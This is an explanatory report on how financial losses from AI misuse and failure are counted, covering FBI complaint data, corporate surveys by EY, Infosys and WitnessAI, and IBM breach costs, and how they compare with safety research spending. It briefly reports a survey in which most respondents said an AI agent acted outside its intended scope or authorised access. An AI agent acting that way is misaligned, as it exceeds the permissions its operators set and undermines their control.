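# Reported financial losses from AI failures and misuse: how the figures are collected, and how they compare with spending on AI safety research

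## What counts as a financial loss from AI

Financial losses from artificial intelligence (AI) are sums of money that people, companies and public bodies lose when someone uses an AI system to do harm, or when a system in ordinary use goes wrong. These systems include chatbots, voice generators, and software that screens job applicants or prices loans. Consultancies, police forces, courts, insurers and academic researchers publish figures for these losses. Most of the figures are reported losses, meaning amounts that a victim, company, court or agency has named, whether or not anyone has checked them.

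The figures differ widely in what they cover, and the two given here are not estimates of worldwide losses from AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), reports $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI. EY (2025), an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 975 senior executives and estimated their companies' combined AI-related losses at $4.3 billion, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

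Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, a March post for the research firm Oxford Economics, concluded that nobody knows the total cost of AI misuse and malfunction because no consistent system tracks it. Working with the IT company HCLTech, Oxford Economics searched listed companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and reviewed published accounts of AI risk in American finance. Companies have to discuss AI-related risks in those filings, but they tend to use generic language that reveals little about how often things go wrong or how badly. Cone and Alfi (2026), in *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, the February study behind the post, proposed a way of measuring incidents and their impacts. As of March, they had not yet tested it with people in the industry.

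Academics who study all kinds of AI harm describe the same gap as the firm, which sells research and so has some interest in pointing out gaps in it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fall outside any framework for reporting incidents. One proposal for a common system, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident.

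### Misuse, bias and deployment failure

Misuse is harm that someone does with AI on purpose. In a hypothetical case, a thief uses a properly working voice generator to clone a finance director's voice from a recorded interview, then phones a clerk at the company and persuades the clerk to wire $200,000 abroad.

Deployment failure is harm caused by wrong outputs or actions from a system in ordinary use. For example, an airline's booking assistant might misread a fare table and sell 3,000 tickets at a tenth of the proper price. The airline would honour the tickets and lose the difference, even though nobody intended any harm.

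A bias loss arises when a system treats some groups worse than others. Suppose a lender uses a scoring model that leads it to charge borrowers from certain postcodes one percentage point more interest than their repayment records justify. On a $20,000 loan, that is about $200 a year. Across 10,000 such borrowers, it is about $2 million a year, and hardly any of them will find out. If a court later orders the lender to refund the money, the bias loss moves from the borrowers to the lender, so counting both the overcharge and the refund would count the same money twice.

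Bias deserves its own heading mainly because it is much harder to see, though the lender's model could also be called a deployment failure, since its outputs are wrong. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 events from late May to mid-November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. Misuse made up 61% of them and unreliable outputs 27%. Very few involved bias, probably because such failures stay inside the organisations where they happen. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that nobody can say how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers need not disclose when AI helps screen candidates and the vendors of hiring software do not report volumes. Low recorded losses from bias are therefore poor evidence that the actual losses are low.

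### AI-related and AI-caused losses

An AI-related loss is one in which AI played some part, or allegedly did. An AI-caused loss is narrower: it is the part of the loss that would not have happened without the AI system. The attributable fraction connects them:

AI-caused loss = AI-related loss × attributable fraction

In the case of the cloned voice, the whole $200,000 is AI-related. But suppose that without a voice generator the thief would have sent a forged email, and that forged emails fool this clerk one time in four. The expected loss without AI is then $50,000, so the AI-caused loss is $150,000 and the attributable fraction is 0.75. The one-in-four rate has to be estimated, because nobody observes what would have happened without the AI system. Most publishers of loss figures do not attempt such estimates.

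The FBI attaches its "AI Related" label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the label can cover losses in which AI made no difference. It can also miss losses that did involve AI because, as the bureau notes, many victims of investment scams do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on AI harms, uses a single category of financial harm for losses "caused or facilitated" by AI. The category includes both voice-clone fraud and surprise bills for AI subscriptions.

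Definitions of an AI incident are similarly loose. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near-harms that implicate an AI system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unsettled whether to include harm that could have happened but did not, since some definitions include it and others exclude it. Including such near misses raises the number of incidents but not the total financial loss.

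The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, a classification scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets a stricter test. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the taxonomy counts an event only if the harm is directly linked to the AI system's behaviour. A direct link is still not enough to establish causation in the sense used here. The cloned voice is directly linked to all $200,000, including the $50,000 that the thief could have expected to get without it.

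Another method starts with the damage from all crime and estimates how much AI adds to it. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Multiplying that baseline by the percentage increase due to AI would give the AI-caused loss, but they left estimating the percentage to future work. A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, yet they judge the data on cybercrime too incomplete for anyone to detect such a rise directly.

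### Direct costs, indirect costs and transfers

Lukosiute and colleagues divide the cost of cybercrime into four parts. Direct costs are the money transferred from victims to criminals. Response costs are spending on investigators, lawyers and new equipment after the event, and defence costs are spending on prevention before it. Indirect costs include interrupted business, damaged reputation and stolen ideas. Their $500 billion figure excludes indirect costs because estimates of those depend more on subjective judgement. The same division works for failures that involve no crime. The airline's missing fares are a direct cost, paying engineers to repair the booking assistant is a response cost, and lost bookings from travellers who go elsewhere next time are an indirect cost.

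Official estimates of the cost of fraud depend heavily on what they count as a loss. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, a study for the Home Office, the British interior ministry, estimated that each fraud against an individual in England and Wales cost about £2,000. Of that, £260 was spent anticipating fraud, £1,600 was the consequences for victims and £130 was the response of police and courts. The consequences include lost working time and a money value for emotional harm, so the figure is larger than what the fraudsters took. The estimated total was £7.3 billion. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* gives a total nearly twice as large, £14.4 billion, but it includes fraud against businesses, which the earlier study left out.

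Economists also distinguish between transferring resources and destroying them. When the thief receives the $200,000, the thief gains exactly what the company loses, so the money is transferred. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) wipes a company's design files and staff spend a month redrawing them, a month of work is lost and nobody gains. The Public Sector Economics Example Bank, a set of teaching cases, describes a car damaged or destroyed by joy-riders as a genuine cost to society, which a stolen car that someone else goes on driving is not in the same way. On this view, much of the airline's loss is also a transfer, since 3,000 passengers got a cheap flight.

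Governments only partly follow the textbook. Haslam and colleagues exclude insurance payouts, because these only move money between a business and an individual, but they count the value of stolen property. In effect, they give the thief's gain no weight. That seems a reasonable choice for a ministry that wants less theft, but it matters a good deal for AI, because the FBI total consists largely of money that moved from victims to criminals. The full $893 million is a social cost if the criminals' gain gets no weight, but the cost is much smaller if it includes only destroyed resources, such as wasted time and the effort that goes into committing and investigating fraud.

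### Which period, and whose money

A loss figure can cover a single year (an annual flow) or everything lost since some starting date (a cumulative total). The FBI figure is an annual flow for 2025. EY's figure could be either. EY's worldwide press release gives no period for the losses, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk*, which covers the British part of the same survey, reports that firms lost the money "over the past year". If executives were counting three years of losses, the $4.3 billion would be about $1.4 billion a year. Research budgets are usually annual, so comparing one with a cumulative loss makes the loss look too large.

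Loss figures also depend on whose losses are counted. Respondents to the EY survey named non-compliance with AI regulations more often than any other AI risk (57%). If non-compliance leads to a fine, the firm loses money and the public treasury gains it. The biased lender, however, gains money from the borrowers it overcharges and records it as income, so a survey of lenders would show no loss until somebody sued. Losses can also pass from one party to another, as when a bank refunds a defrauded customer, and a careless count could include the same sum for both.

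The law has not settled who should bear many of these costs. An EconoFact piece on AI and liability mentions fines on law firms that cited court cases invented by AI, and raises the questions of who should pay for such harms and what part insurers should play. According to TIME, the AI developer is also unknown in more than a third of incident reports since 2023.

### Where the figures come from

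Nearly all the published figures come from five kinds of source, each with its own gaps. Models, one of these kinds, produce figures without a record of AI losses behind them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which sets out a method for insuring AI agents, checked its loss categories against 10,037 cyber incidents and found that all but one incident fit. The paper notes that this supports the categories but does not show how often AI agents fail.

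| Kind of source | Who produces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company surveys | Consulting and research firms, such as EY | Losses to customers and the public; losses that executives do not know about; smaller companies, in EY's case |
| Crime complaints | Police bodies, such as the FBI | Victims who never report, or who do not notice the AI; most bias losses and deployment failures; most indirect costs |
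| Incident databases | Non-profit groups and international bodies, such as the OECD | Events that no journalist covers; slow or scattered harm; often the sum of money |
| Court and company records | Courts, regulators and listed companies | Private settlements; incidents that companies mention only in general terms |
| Insurers' and forecasters' models | Insurers, consultancies and academics | Observed AI losses, for which the models substitute data from neighbouring fields |

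### The comparison with spending on safety research

People often compare financial losses from AI with spending on AI safety research, usually to judge whether the spending is too low. This research is meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse. Companies, charities and governments fund it, and governments do so partly through bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

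Safety research pays for itself if it prevents at least as much loss as it costs, so the gap between reported losses and research spending cannot by itself show whether the spending is worthwhile. The relevant losses are those that AI causes and research could prevent. Some AI-related fraud would happen without AI, and some failures call for ordinary care more than new science. However, part of the research aims at harms that have not happened yet and so appear in no record of past losses. The remaining questions are how much loss safety research would have to prevent each year to repay its cost, and whether the published figures give good reason to think it could.

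## Surveys that ask companies what AI has cost them

Many losses that companies suffer from AI never reach a court, a regulator or a newspaper. A bank whose chatbot quotes the wrong mortgage rates for a week can correct the rates, compensate the customers and tell nobody else. But an executive can report such a loss in an anonymous survey without naming the company. Survey publishers also ask the same question of companies with and without losses, so they can work out what share lost money, which nobody can do from a collection of news reports. EY's estimate of $4.3 billion comes from a survey of this kind.

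### How EY arrived at $4.3 billion

The survey was the second in a series on what EY calls responsible AI. According to EY's October 2025 press release, 975 C-suite leaders (the most senior executives, such as chief executives and finance chiefs) completed an anonymous online questionnaire. They worked in 21 countries for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and all had some responsibility for AI. The release dates the fieldwork to August and September in one place and to July and August in another, and it gives the number of job roles as 11 and then as 10. These inconsistencies do not affect the loss figures, but they suggest that the release may not have been checked carefully.

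Almost all the executives (99%) reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, an article with fuller findings, puts the average loss at $4.4 million for companies that had experienced such risks, and the total for the sample at $4.3 billion. EY calls the average a conservative estimate.

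EY probably asked executives to choose from bands of losses, since it could have calculated the average without estimating if they had given exact sums. Survey firms often offer bands, such as "$1 million to $5 million", and choose a value for each one afterwards. EY's article also compares companies that lost "US$1 million or less" with companies that lost more than $10 million. Neither the article nor the press release lists the bands, the share of executives who chose each one, or the value EY gave it. The article attaches a footnote to the average, but its main text doesn't explain the method or what makes the estimate conservative.

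According to the percentages EY published, about 35% of the companies lost something but no more than $1 million each, so together they account for at most 8% of the total. The 64% with larger losses must then have lost an average of between $6.3 million and $6.8 million each. Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on losses above $1 million. If EY used bands, the top one might have been "more than $10 million", which has no midpoint. If a tenth of the companies chose that band, valuing their losses at $20 million each instead of $10 million would raise the average for the whole sample by $1 million. If "conservative" means that EY picked low values, the true average could be much higher, provided that the executives' answers were right.

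EY seems to have multiplied the average loss by all 975 companies, although the average applies only to the 965 or so that had losses. Multiplying $4.4 million by 975 gives $4.29 billion, which is closer to the published total of $4.3 billion than the $4.25 billion for 965 companies. Rounding makes it impossible to be sure, because an unrounded average of $4.42 million would give $4.27 billion for 965 companies, which also rounds to $4.3 billion. The difference is only about 1%, far less than the uncertainty about the bands.

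A second version of the total, $4.4 billion in combined losses, is harder to explain. It appears in Sterling's Reuters story, *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows*. An average that rounds to $4.4 million can't produce that total, because even $4.45 million for each of 975 companies comes to less than $4.35 billion. The most likely explanation is that the average and the total got mixed up.

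Both versions describe only the companies in the sample. EY did not extrapolate its total to companies worldwide, and nobody else has a sound basis for doing so, because the method note does not explain how EY found its 975 executives. The national results are even less reliable because their samples are small. EY's British release covers 100 respondents, of whom 98% reported losses and 55% reported losses above $1 million, with an average of $3.9 million. The release describes the 55% as "nearly two-thirds", which is much closer to the global figure of 64%. For Singapore, EY (2025) had 30 respondents. All of them reported losses and 63% reported losses above $1 million, but each respondent accounts for more than three percentage points.

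It is also unclear how well the executives knew what AI had cost their companies. EY asked them to match the right controls to five AI risks, and only 12% got all five right, with 6% of chief executives and 3% of chief marketing officers doing so. An executive who fails that test may still know what a particular incident cost. But companies do not normally record losses from AI separately in their accounts, so a marketing chief asked for the figure in an online questionnaire is probably guessing.

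### What EY counted as a loss

The companies most often reported harm from non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). These add up to 165%, so many companies must have named more than one. The percentages are shares of companies, not of money, so they don't show how much of the $4.3 billion came from each type of harm.

Biased outputs are the clearest safety failure on the list, and research on testing and training could plausibly reduce them. EY's non-compliance category is more mixed, because a company can break the rules by using a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants or by failing to file the right documents for a tool that works well. EY also found that legal liability had been less prominent so far, which may mean that much of the non-compliance cost companies money to fix but didn't lead to a lawsuit.

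Damage to sustainability goals seems to have little to do with safety. EY's British release describes the problem as "high energy usage", which 52% of the British respondents reported. A model that uses more electricity than planned raises the company's bills and emissions while working as its designers intended, and safety research is not meant to reduce that running cost. The British list also includes inaccurate or poor-quality training data (53%), which can cause a safety failure, though the remedy is often ordinary data cleaning.

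So some unknown part of EY's total is relevant to a comparison with safety research, and EY's newer surveys do not help to isolate it. In December 2026 EY released its first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 business and government leaders, and that 99% had seen at least one problem or near miss with an AI agent in the previous 12 months that required someone to step in or repair the damage. EY did not assess how severe the problems were, so this survey cannot replace the $4.3 billion figure.

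Far fewer companies report AI incidents when the question asks only about those that caused harm. In September, EY (2026) published another survey, of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large American public companies. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's short summary, reports that 36% of agent users had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. TechInformed describes a similar pattern in a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, in which 65% of respondents said that an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, but only 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation.

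These surveys asked different people different questions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, they make EY's 2025 figure of 99% easier to believe, because it had no minimum loss, so even a few hours of a programmer's time could count. They are also consistent with the 64% with losses above $1 million. At a company with $1 billion in revenue, $1 million is only a tenth of one percent of revenue, and many executives would not call that material.

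### How three other surveys compare

Other publishers have asked large companies similar questions. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, surveyed executives in March and April 2025, a few months before EY, for *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025). WitnessAI, which sells software for securing AI, released its results in July 2026, and Lagonsin (2026) reported them for the trade site SecurityBrief in *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds*. IBM (2026) published the latest edition of its yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report the same month. Cybersecurity Dive describes IBM's sample.

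| Survey | Who took part | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2025 | 975 top executives in 21 countries; revenue above $1 billion | Losses from "AI-related risks", including breaches of AI rules | The past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine | Average $4.4 million; 64% above $1 million |
| Infosys, 2025 | 1,502 senior executives in seven countries; revenue above $1 billion | Lost revenue and added costs from AI incidents, without fines, reputational damage or data breaches | Two years | Average about $800,000; 26% above $1 million |
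| WitnessAI, 2026, from Lagonsin | 300 executives; at least 1,000 employees | Cost of AI-related security incidents | One year | 43% at $2 million or more |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations in 16 countries, all with a data breach | Cost of a breach | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | Average $6 million where attackers used AI |

Infosys and EY surveyed companies of the same size in the same year, but their results differ widely. The Infosys average comes to $400,000 a year per company. If EY's executives were reporting on a single year, EY's average is 11 times as large. Infosys also estimated the annual cost to all businesses worldwide at $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion. Even the top of that range is well below the total EY reports for 975 companies.

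Unlike EY, Infosys published its bands. Of the executives, 4% reported no monetary loss, 15% less than $100,000, 27% between $100,000 and $500,000, 26% between $500,000 and $1 million, 18% between $1 million and $2 million, and 8% more than $2 million. The remaining 2% could not disclose a figure. Anyone can use these numbers to retrace Infosys's estimate that its sample lost between $750 million and $1.5 billion in total over two years. Placing every answer at the bottom of its band gives $746 million, which fits the lower end. Placing every answer at the top gives about $1.5 billion if the companies in the open-ended top band lost a little under $3 million each.

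That last figure is an assumption, and the average depends heavily on it. If the 8% of companies in the top band had lost $20 million each, the average for the whole sample would be about $2.2 million instead of $800,000, even though every company would have given the same answer.

Part of the gap between the two surveys arises because Infosys excluded fines from its loss figures, while non-compliance is the most common problem in EY's results. EY also covered regions that Infosys did not, including the Middle East, India and Africa. The answer bands may also have contributed, since people tend to treat the range of answers offered as a hint about what is normal, and the top Infosys band was "more than $2 million". It is unclear whether these differences explain the full factor of 11.

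Two of the Infosys results also seem at odds. Among executives who rated the damage from AI incidents, 39% called it "severe" or "extremely severe", which Infosys defines as damage that threatened the company's existence. Yet 72% of the full sample reported losing less than $1 million over two years, at companies that take in more than $1 billion a year. Infosys points to reputational damage, which executives seem to fear more than direct losses, and notes that many AI projects were still small. It seems just as likely that executives chose a strong word without thinking hard about the definition. If so, their answers about money may deserve caution too.

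WitnessAI's results are closer to EY's than to those of Infosys. For the year, 43% of the executives reported costs of $2 million or more, including 17% who reported between $10 million and $24.9 million. Even if every company's costs were at the bottom of its range, and every company below $2 million lost nothing, the average would be $2.2 million. Only 21% said that their most significant incident had cost $1 million or more, so at least 22% of the companies must have reached $2 million through three or more smaller incidents. That is possible, since 86% had investigated at least one incident during the year, but the executives may also have added up their costs loosely.

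In WitnessAI's sample, 68% of C-suite executives were fully confident that they could see the AI tools and agents in use at their company, compared with 46% of the vice presidents overseeing the work. EY surveyed only C-suite executives, who may have the most confidence and the least direct knowledge.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, compiles the data for IBM's reports on data breaches, and every organisation in the sample has had a breach. The average is therefore a cost per breach. Multiplying it by a number of companies would make no sense, because the sample excludes companies that haven't had one. The overall average was $4.99 million in the 2026 edition, up from $4.44 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

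IBM's main finding about AI is that attackers used it in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than the year before. Most of these attacks involved deepfake impersonation (faked voices or video of real people) or malicious software made with the help of AI. The $6 million average is the whole cost of such a breach, so it is an AI-related loss. IBM compares it with the overall average of $4.99 million. The difference of about $1 million is not necessarily the part that AI caused, but if it were, the attributable fraction would be roughly one sixth.

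The comparison cannot support that reading, because the overall average includes accidental breaches while the $6 million covers only malicious ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from malice. Attackers who use AI may also choose richer targets. Either would make one sixth too high. But some of the breaches might not have happened without AI, and AI would account for their entire cost. IBM's other AI finding does not isolate AI's contribution either. CIO Dive's sister publication reports that shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without permission, played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier.

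A single deepfake fraud could also turn up in several of these surveys at once, so their totals should not simply be added together.

### Why a few answers can decide the average

Criminologists and security researchers met the same difficulties with cybercrime long before anyone surveyed companies about AI. *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys*, a 2011 paper by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, argued that most survey estimates of cybercrime losses were close to worthless. In many of them, a handful of answers, sometimes only one or two, made up most of the total.

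A loss cannot be less than zero, so a company that lost $1 million can understate its loss by at most $1 million but overstate it by any amount. A company that lost nothing can only overstate its loss. Accidental wrong answers in an opinion poll roughly cancel each other out, but the large mistakes in a survey of losses all push the average up.

The title of the paper refers to surveys of sexual behaviour, which have the same problem. Men report more female partners on average than women report male partners, although the two averages must match in a population with equal numbers of men and women. Much of the gap comes from a small number of men who give very high figures. Researchers can detect the error only because they can check the men's answers against the women's, and there is no matching set of answers for corporate losses from AI.

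If the executives in EY's survey had typed in exact sums, one false report of a $500 million loss would have raised the average across the 975 companies by about $513,000, from $4.4 million to $4.9 million. The total would have risen from $4.3 billion to $4.8 billion. To cancel the error, about 114 companies with average losses would have had to report no loss. Such an error could also be accidental. For example, an executive in Tokyo might type 500 million while thinking in yen, when the real loss was roughly $3 million.

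The distortion is much greater when a publisher scales the sample up to a whole population. In Florêncio and Herley's example, one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000. Scaled up to 200 million adults, that claim adds $10 billion to the estimated national loss.

Even if a survey is well run and every company answers honestly and accurately, its average can be far off, because the real losses are probably heavy-tailed, with a few very large ones making up most of the total. If one company in 2,000 lost $2 billion to an AI failure each year, those losses would average $1 million per company across all companies. A random sample of 975 companies would have about a 61% chance of including none of the companies with these losses, which would make its average $1 million too low. Including one would add about $2 million to the average, making it about $1 million too high.

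Answer bands partly protect the average from false answers. If EY counted every loss in its top band as $10 million, a false answer of $500 million would move the average by only about $10,000. But a real loss of $500 million would also be counted as $10 million, and the average would depend on the value EY chose for the band. Without knowing how EY calculated the average, outsiders cannot tell which of these weaknesses applies to the $4.4 million figure.

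A few extreme answers cannot explain why the EY and Infosys surveys disagree. An outlier can distort an average, but it hardly changes the share of companies with losses above a given amount, which was 64% for EY and 26% for Infosys. The typical company lost more than $1 million in EY's sample, and between $500,000 and $1 million over two years in the Infosys sample. This gap in typical losses suggests that the surveys differ because of the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents or the costs included.

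Refusals could partly explain the result, because executives who have had trouble with AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI risk than those who have not. EY's method note gives no response rate, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What the publishers sell

EY, Infosys, WitnessAI and IBM all sell help with the problem they measure. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises a service for making companies' use of AI accountable. The Infosys report ends by describing the company's product for scanning, shielding and steering AI projects. WitnessAI's chief executive, Rick Caccia, told readers of its results that complete visibility into AI systems was "the direct path to unlocking AI's true ROI" (return on investment). Some readers also have a stake in high figures. SecureWorld's article about the IBM study, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), describes the study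 as the report that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget".

A figure can be accurate even if the firm that produced it has a commercial interest in the result. A consultancy that works with hundreds of large companies may be well placed to ask them about their losses, and few organisations without something to sell would pay for such a survey. The interest matters most when the consultancy makes choices that readers cannot see, such as whether to count energy use as a loss, and when it recommends what companies should do next.

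EY found that companies with losses above $10 million had on average 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for companies with losses of $1 million or less. EY took this as a sign that executives need more training. The controls may well have reduced losses, but companies with riskier AI projects could also have both larger losses and weaker controls. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

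In the Infosys survey, by contrast, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI reported 16% higher losses than companies with smaller teams. Infosys suggested, sensibly, that companies with large teams run more AI projects and notice more of what goes wrong. If so, a company with poor oversight may report low losses because it does not notice all of them.

Infosys argues for better practice by comparing losses per AI project. Companies that met all of its standards lost $10,700 per project, 39% less than the $17,600 lost by companies that met only some. However, Infosys wrote the standards itself, and only 25 of the 1,502 companies met them all. With so few companies, one or two large losses could have erased the difference.

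Infosys also published a result that does not obviously help its sales. The companies in its survey lost about 8% of their AI spending to incidents and spent 25% of it on responsible AI, so they spent roughly three times as much on prevention as they lost, at least in the kinds of loss that Infosys counted. WitnessAI's respondents reported similar budgets, with 54% of them spending between 21% and 45% of their AI money on managing risk. The losses might have been much larger without that spending, but neither survey can show by how much.

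## Fraud complaints that mention AI

A fraud victim who complains to the police describes one event and usually knows how much money left the account, whereas an executive answering a survey has to estimate what AI cost a whole company over a year or more. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, receives almost 3,000 complaints a day from individuals and businesses, and its report for 2025 was the first to include a separate figure for AI.

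### How a complaint gets the AI label

Suppose a retired teacher sees a video of a famous investor recommending a trading website. The teacher sends the site $60,000 in cryptocurrency, cannot withdraw it, suspects that the video was a deepfake and files a complaint on IC3's website. The form has no box for marking the complaint as a scam or choosing a type of scam, as Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress in *Consumer Protection* on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body. The teacher has to describe what happened in an open text field.

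An IC3 analyst may then read the story and assign a crime type, in this case investment fraud, and an "adjusted loss", the analyst's figure for the money actually lost. The FBI allows only one crime type per complaint. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", which suggests they do not review all of them. They also remove duplicate losses as far as they can, and the figures may change as investigations proceed.

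The "AI Related" label is separate from the crime type. It is one of three tags that the FBI calls descriptors, and another covers cryptocurrency, so the teacher's complaint could carry both. Because the AI label requires only that the complaint mention AI, the teacher's suspicion is enough even if nobody examines the video.

The label therefore means only that a complaint mentioned AI, whether or not an investigator confirmed its use. The FBI's own commentary is looser than its definition, describing romance scams "with a likely AI-nexus" and business losses to "scams involving AI". Some news coverage went further. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the labelled investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", which the definition does not support.

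### The figures for 2025

IC3 counted 22,364 complaints with the AI label in 2025, and their reported losses totaled $893 million. They made up 2.2% of all complaints and accounted for 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The averages and percentages in this table are calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Crime type | Complaints with the AI label | Losses | Average loss | Share of all reported losses of this type |
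|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | 2.4% |
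| All complaints with the label | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $40,000 | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up about a fifth of the complaints with the AI label but 71% of the reported losses. People aged 60 and over also account for a large part of the losses. They filed 3,143 of the complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint.

Only 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI, and the losses they reported were surprisingly small. Cloned voices and faked video calls seem most useful in this kind of fraud, where criminals pose as a boss or supplier and ask for a payment. One more case the size of the deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, which cost about $25 million, would nearly double the year's total for this category. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, probably the best-known use of voice cloning, came to a little over $5 million.

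The reported losses are also incomplete for victims who did complain. For ransomware, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the FBI leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside repair firms. Its AI table lists 16 ransomware complaints with a total loss of $0. However, victims get some of the money back. Across all kinds of fraud, IC3 helped banks freeze $679 million in 2025, 58% of the money at stake in the cases where it stepped in.

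There is no earlier AI figure to compare with these. If the total rises in 2026, part of the rise may come from victims who have learned to suspect AI.

### Tables that do not match

The AI losses for the individual crime types in the FBI's report add up to $798.6 million, $94.8 million less than the headline figure. The table omits a larger share of the complaints, about 40%, accounting for only 13,496 of the 22,364 with the AI label.

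The report's main tables have the same problem. Their crime types cover 768,452 of the 1,008,597 complaints and $20.3 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses. The simplest explanation is that complaints no analyst has reviewed have no crime type. The missing AI complaints average about $10,700 each in losses, compared with $59,200 for those in the table, which would make sense if analysts read the complaints with large losses first. But the FBI also states that a descriptor can be chosen only after a crime type, which would mean that every complaint with the AI label should have a crime type. The FBI does not explain the discrepancy.

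Two tables also list different figures for complaints labeled both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI table has 7,623 of them, with losses of $659 million, while the cryptocurrency table has 8,712, with losses of $742 million, a difference of 1,089 complaints and $83 million. Missing crime types could explain this too, though the figures don't prove it. If the AI table leaves out complaints without a crime type and the cryptocurrency table includes them, those 1,089 complaints would account for most of the missing $94.8 million.

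At least one inconsistency in the report must have another cause. The FBI lists $546 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon, but only $193 million in losses from all online crime in the state. Perhaps it drew up the two tables at different times, or corrected a very large loss in one but not the other. The AI total is still usable, but "between $800 million and $900 million" is a fairer description of it than a figure given to the dollar.

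### Victims who miss AI, and victims who mention it wrongly

The FBI concludes that many victims of investment fraud don't realize AI was used. Its evidence is that victims who mentioned AI lost $632 million, while all investment fraud victims together lost more than $8 billion. The conclusion may well be right, but the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI and every victim noticed when they did.

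A better reason to expect missing cases is that the most common uses of AI are hard to notice. According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Someone who receives a fluent, friendly message cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, whereas a faked video of a celebrity at least gives the victim a reason to be suspicious. The label is therefore probably more likely to miss scams in which the AI is hard to notice. Members of the Senate Aging Committee raised this problem in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, how it identifies AI in a scam if the consumer has not noticed any.

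Other complaints mention AI even though the criminals did not use it. A victim may mistake a skilled impersonator or an edited clip for a deepfake. Criminals may also falsely claim to offer AI products. If the website that took the teacher's $60,000 had promised profits from an "AI trading bot", the complaint would mention AI even if no bot existed and a person had written every message. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, describes the agency's cases against companies that misrepresented how powerful their AI was or how much money it could make for customers. This kind of pitch best suits investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI losses in the FBI's figures.

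Unnoticed AI lowers the FBI's total and mistaken mentions raise it, and neither effect has been measured. If 30% of the $893 million came from complaints in which AI was only a sales pitch or a mistaken guess, about $625 million would remain. If that were only a quarter of the losses to AI scams reported to IC3, because victims didn't recognise the AI in the rest, the true figure would be about $2.5 billion. If it were nine tenths, the true figure would be about $695 million, which is less than the FBI's total. All three shares are invented for illustration. A researcher could estimate the share of mistaken mentions by reading a random sample of the complaints. Estimating how often victims recognise AI is harder because it requires evidence from the scammers.

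### How much fraud victims report

Even if every complaint were labelled correctly, the data would omit victims who don't complain, and surveys show that most don't. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) analysed a government survey that asked American adults about seven types of personal fraud. An estimated 3.0 million people, or 1.25% of adults, had been victims in the previous year. About 14% of them had reported it to the police, according to the Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs.

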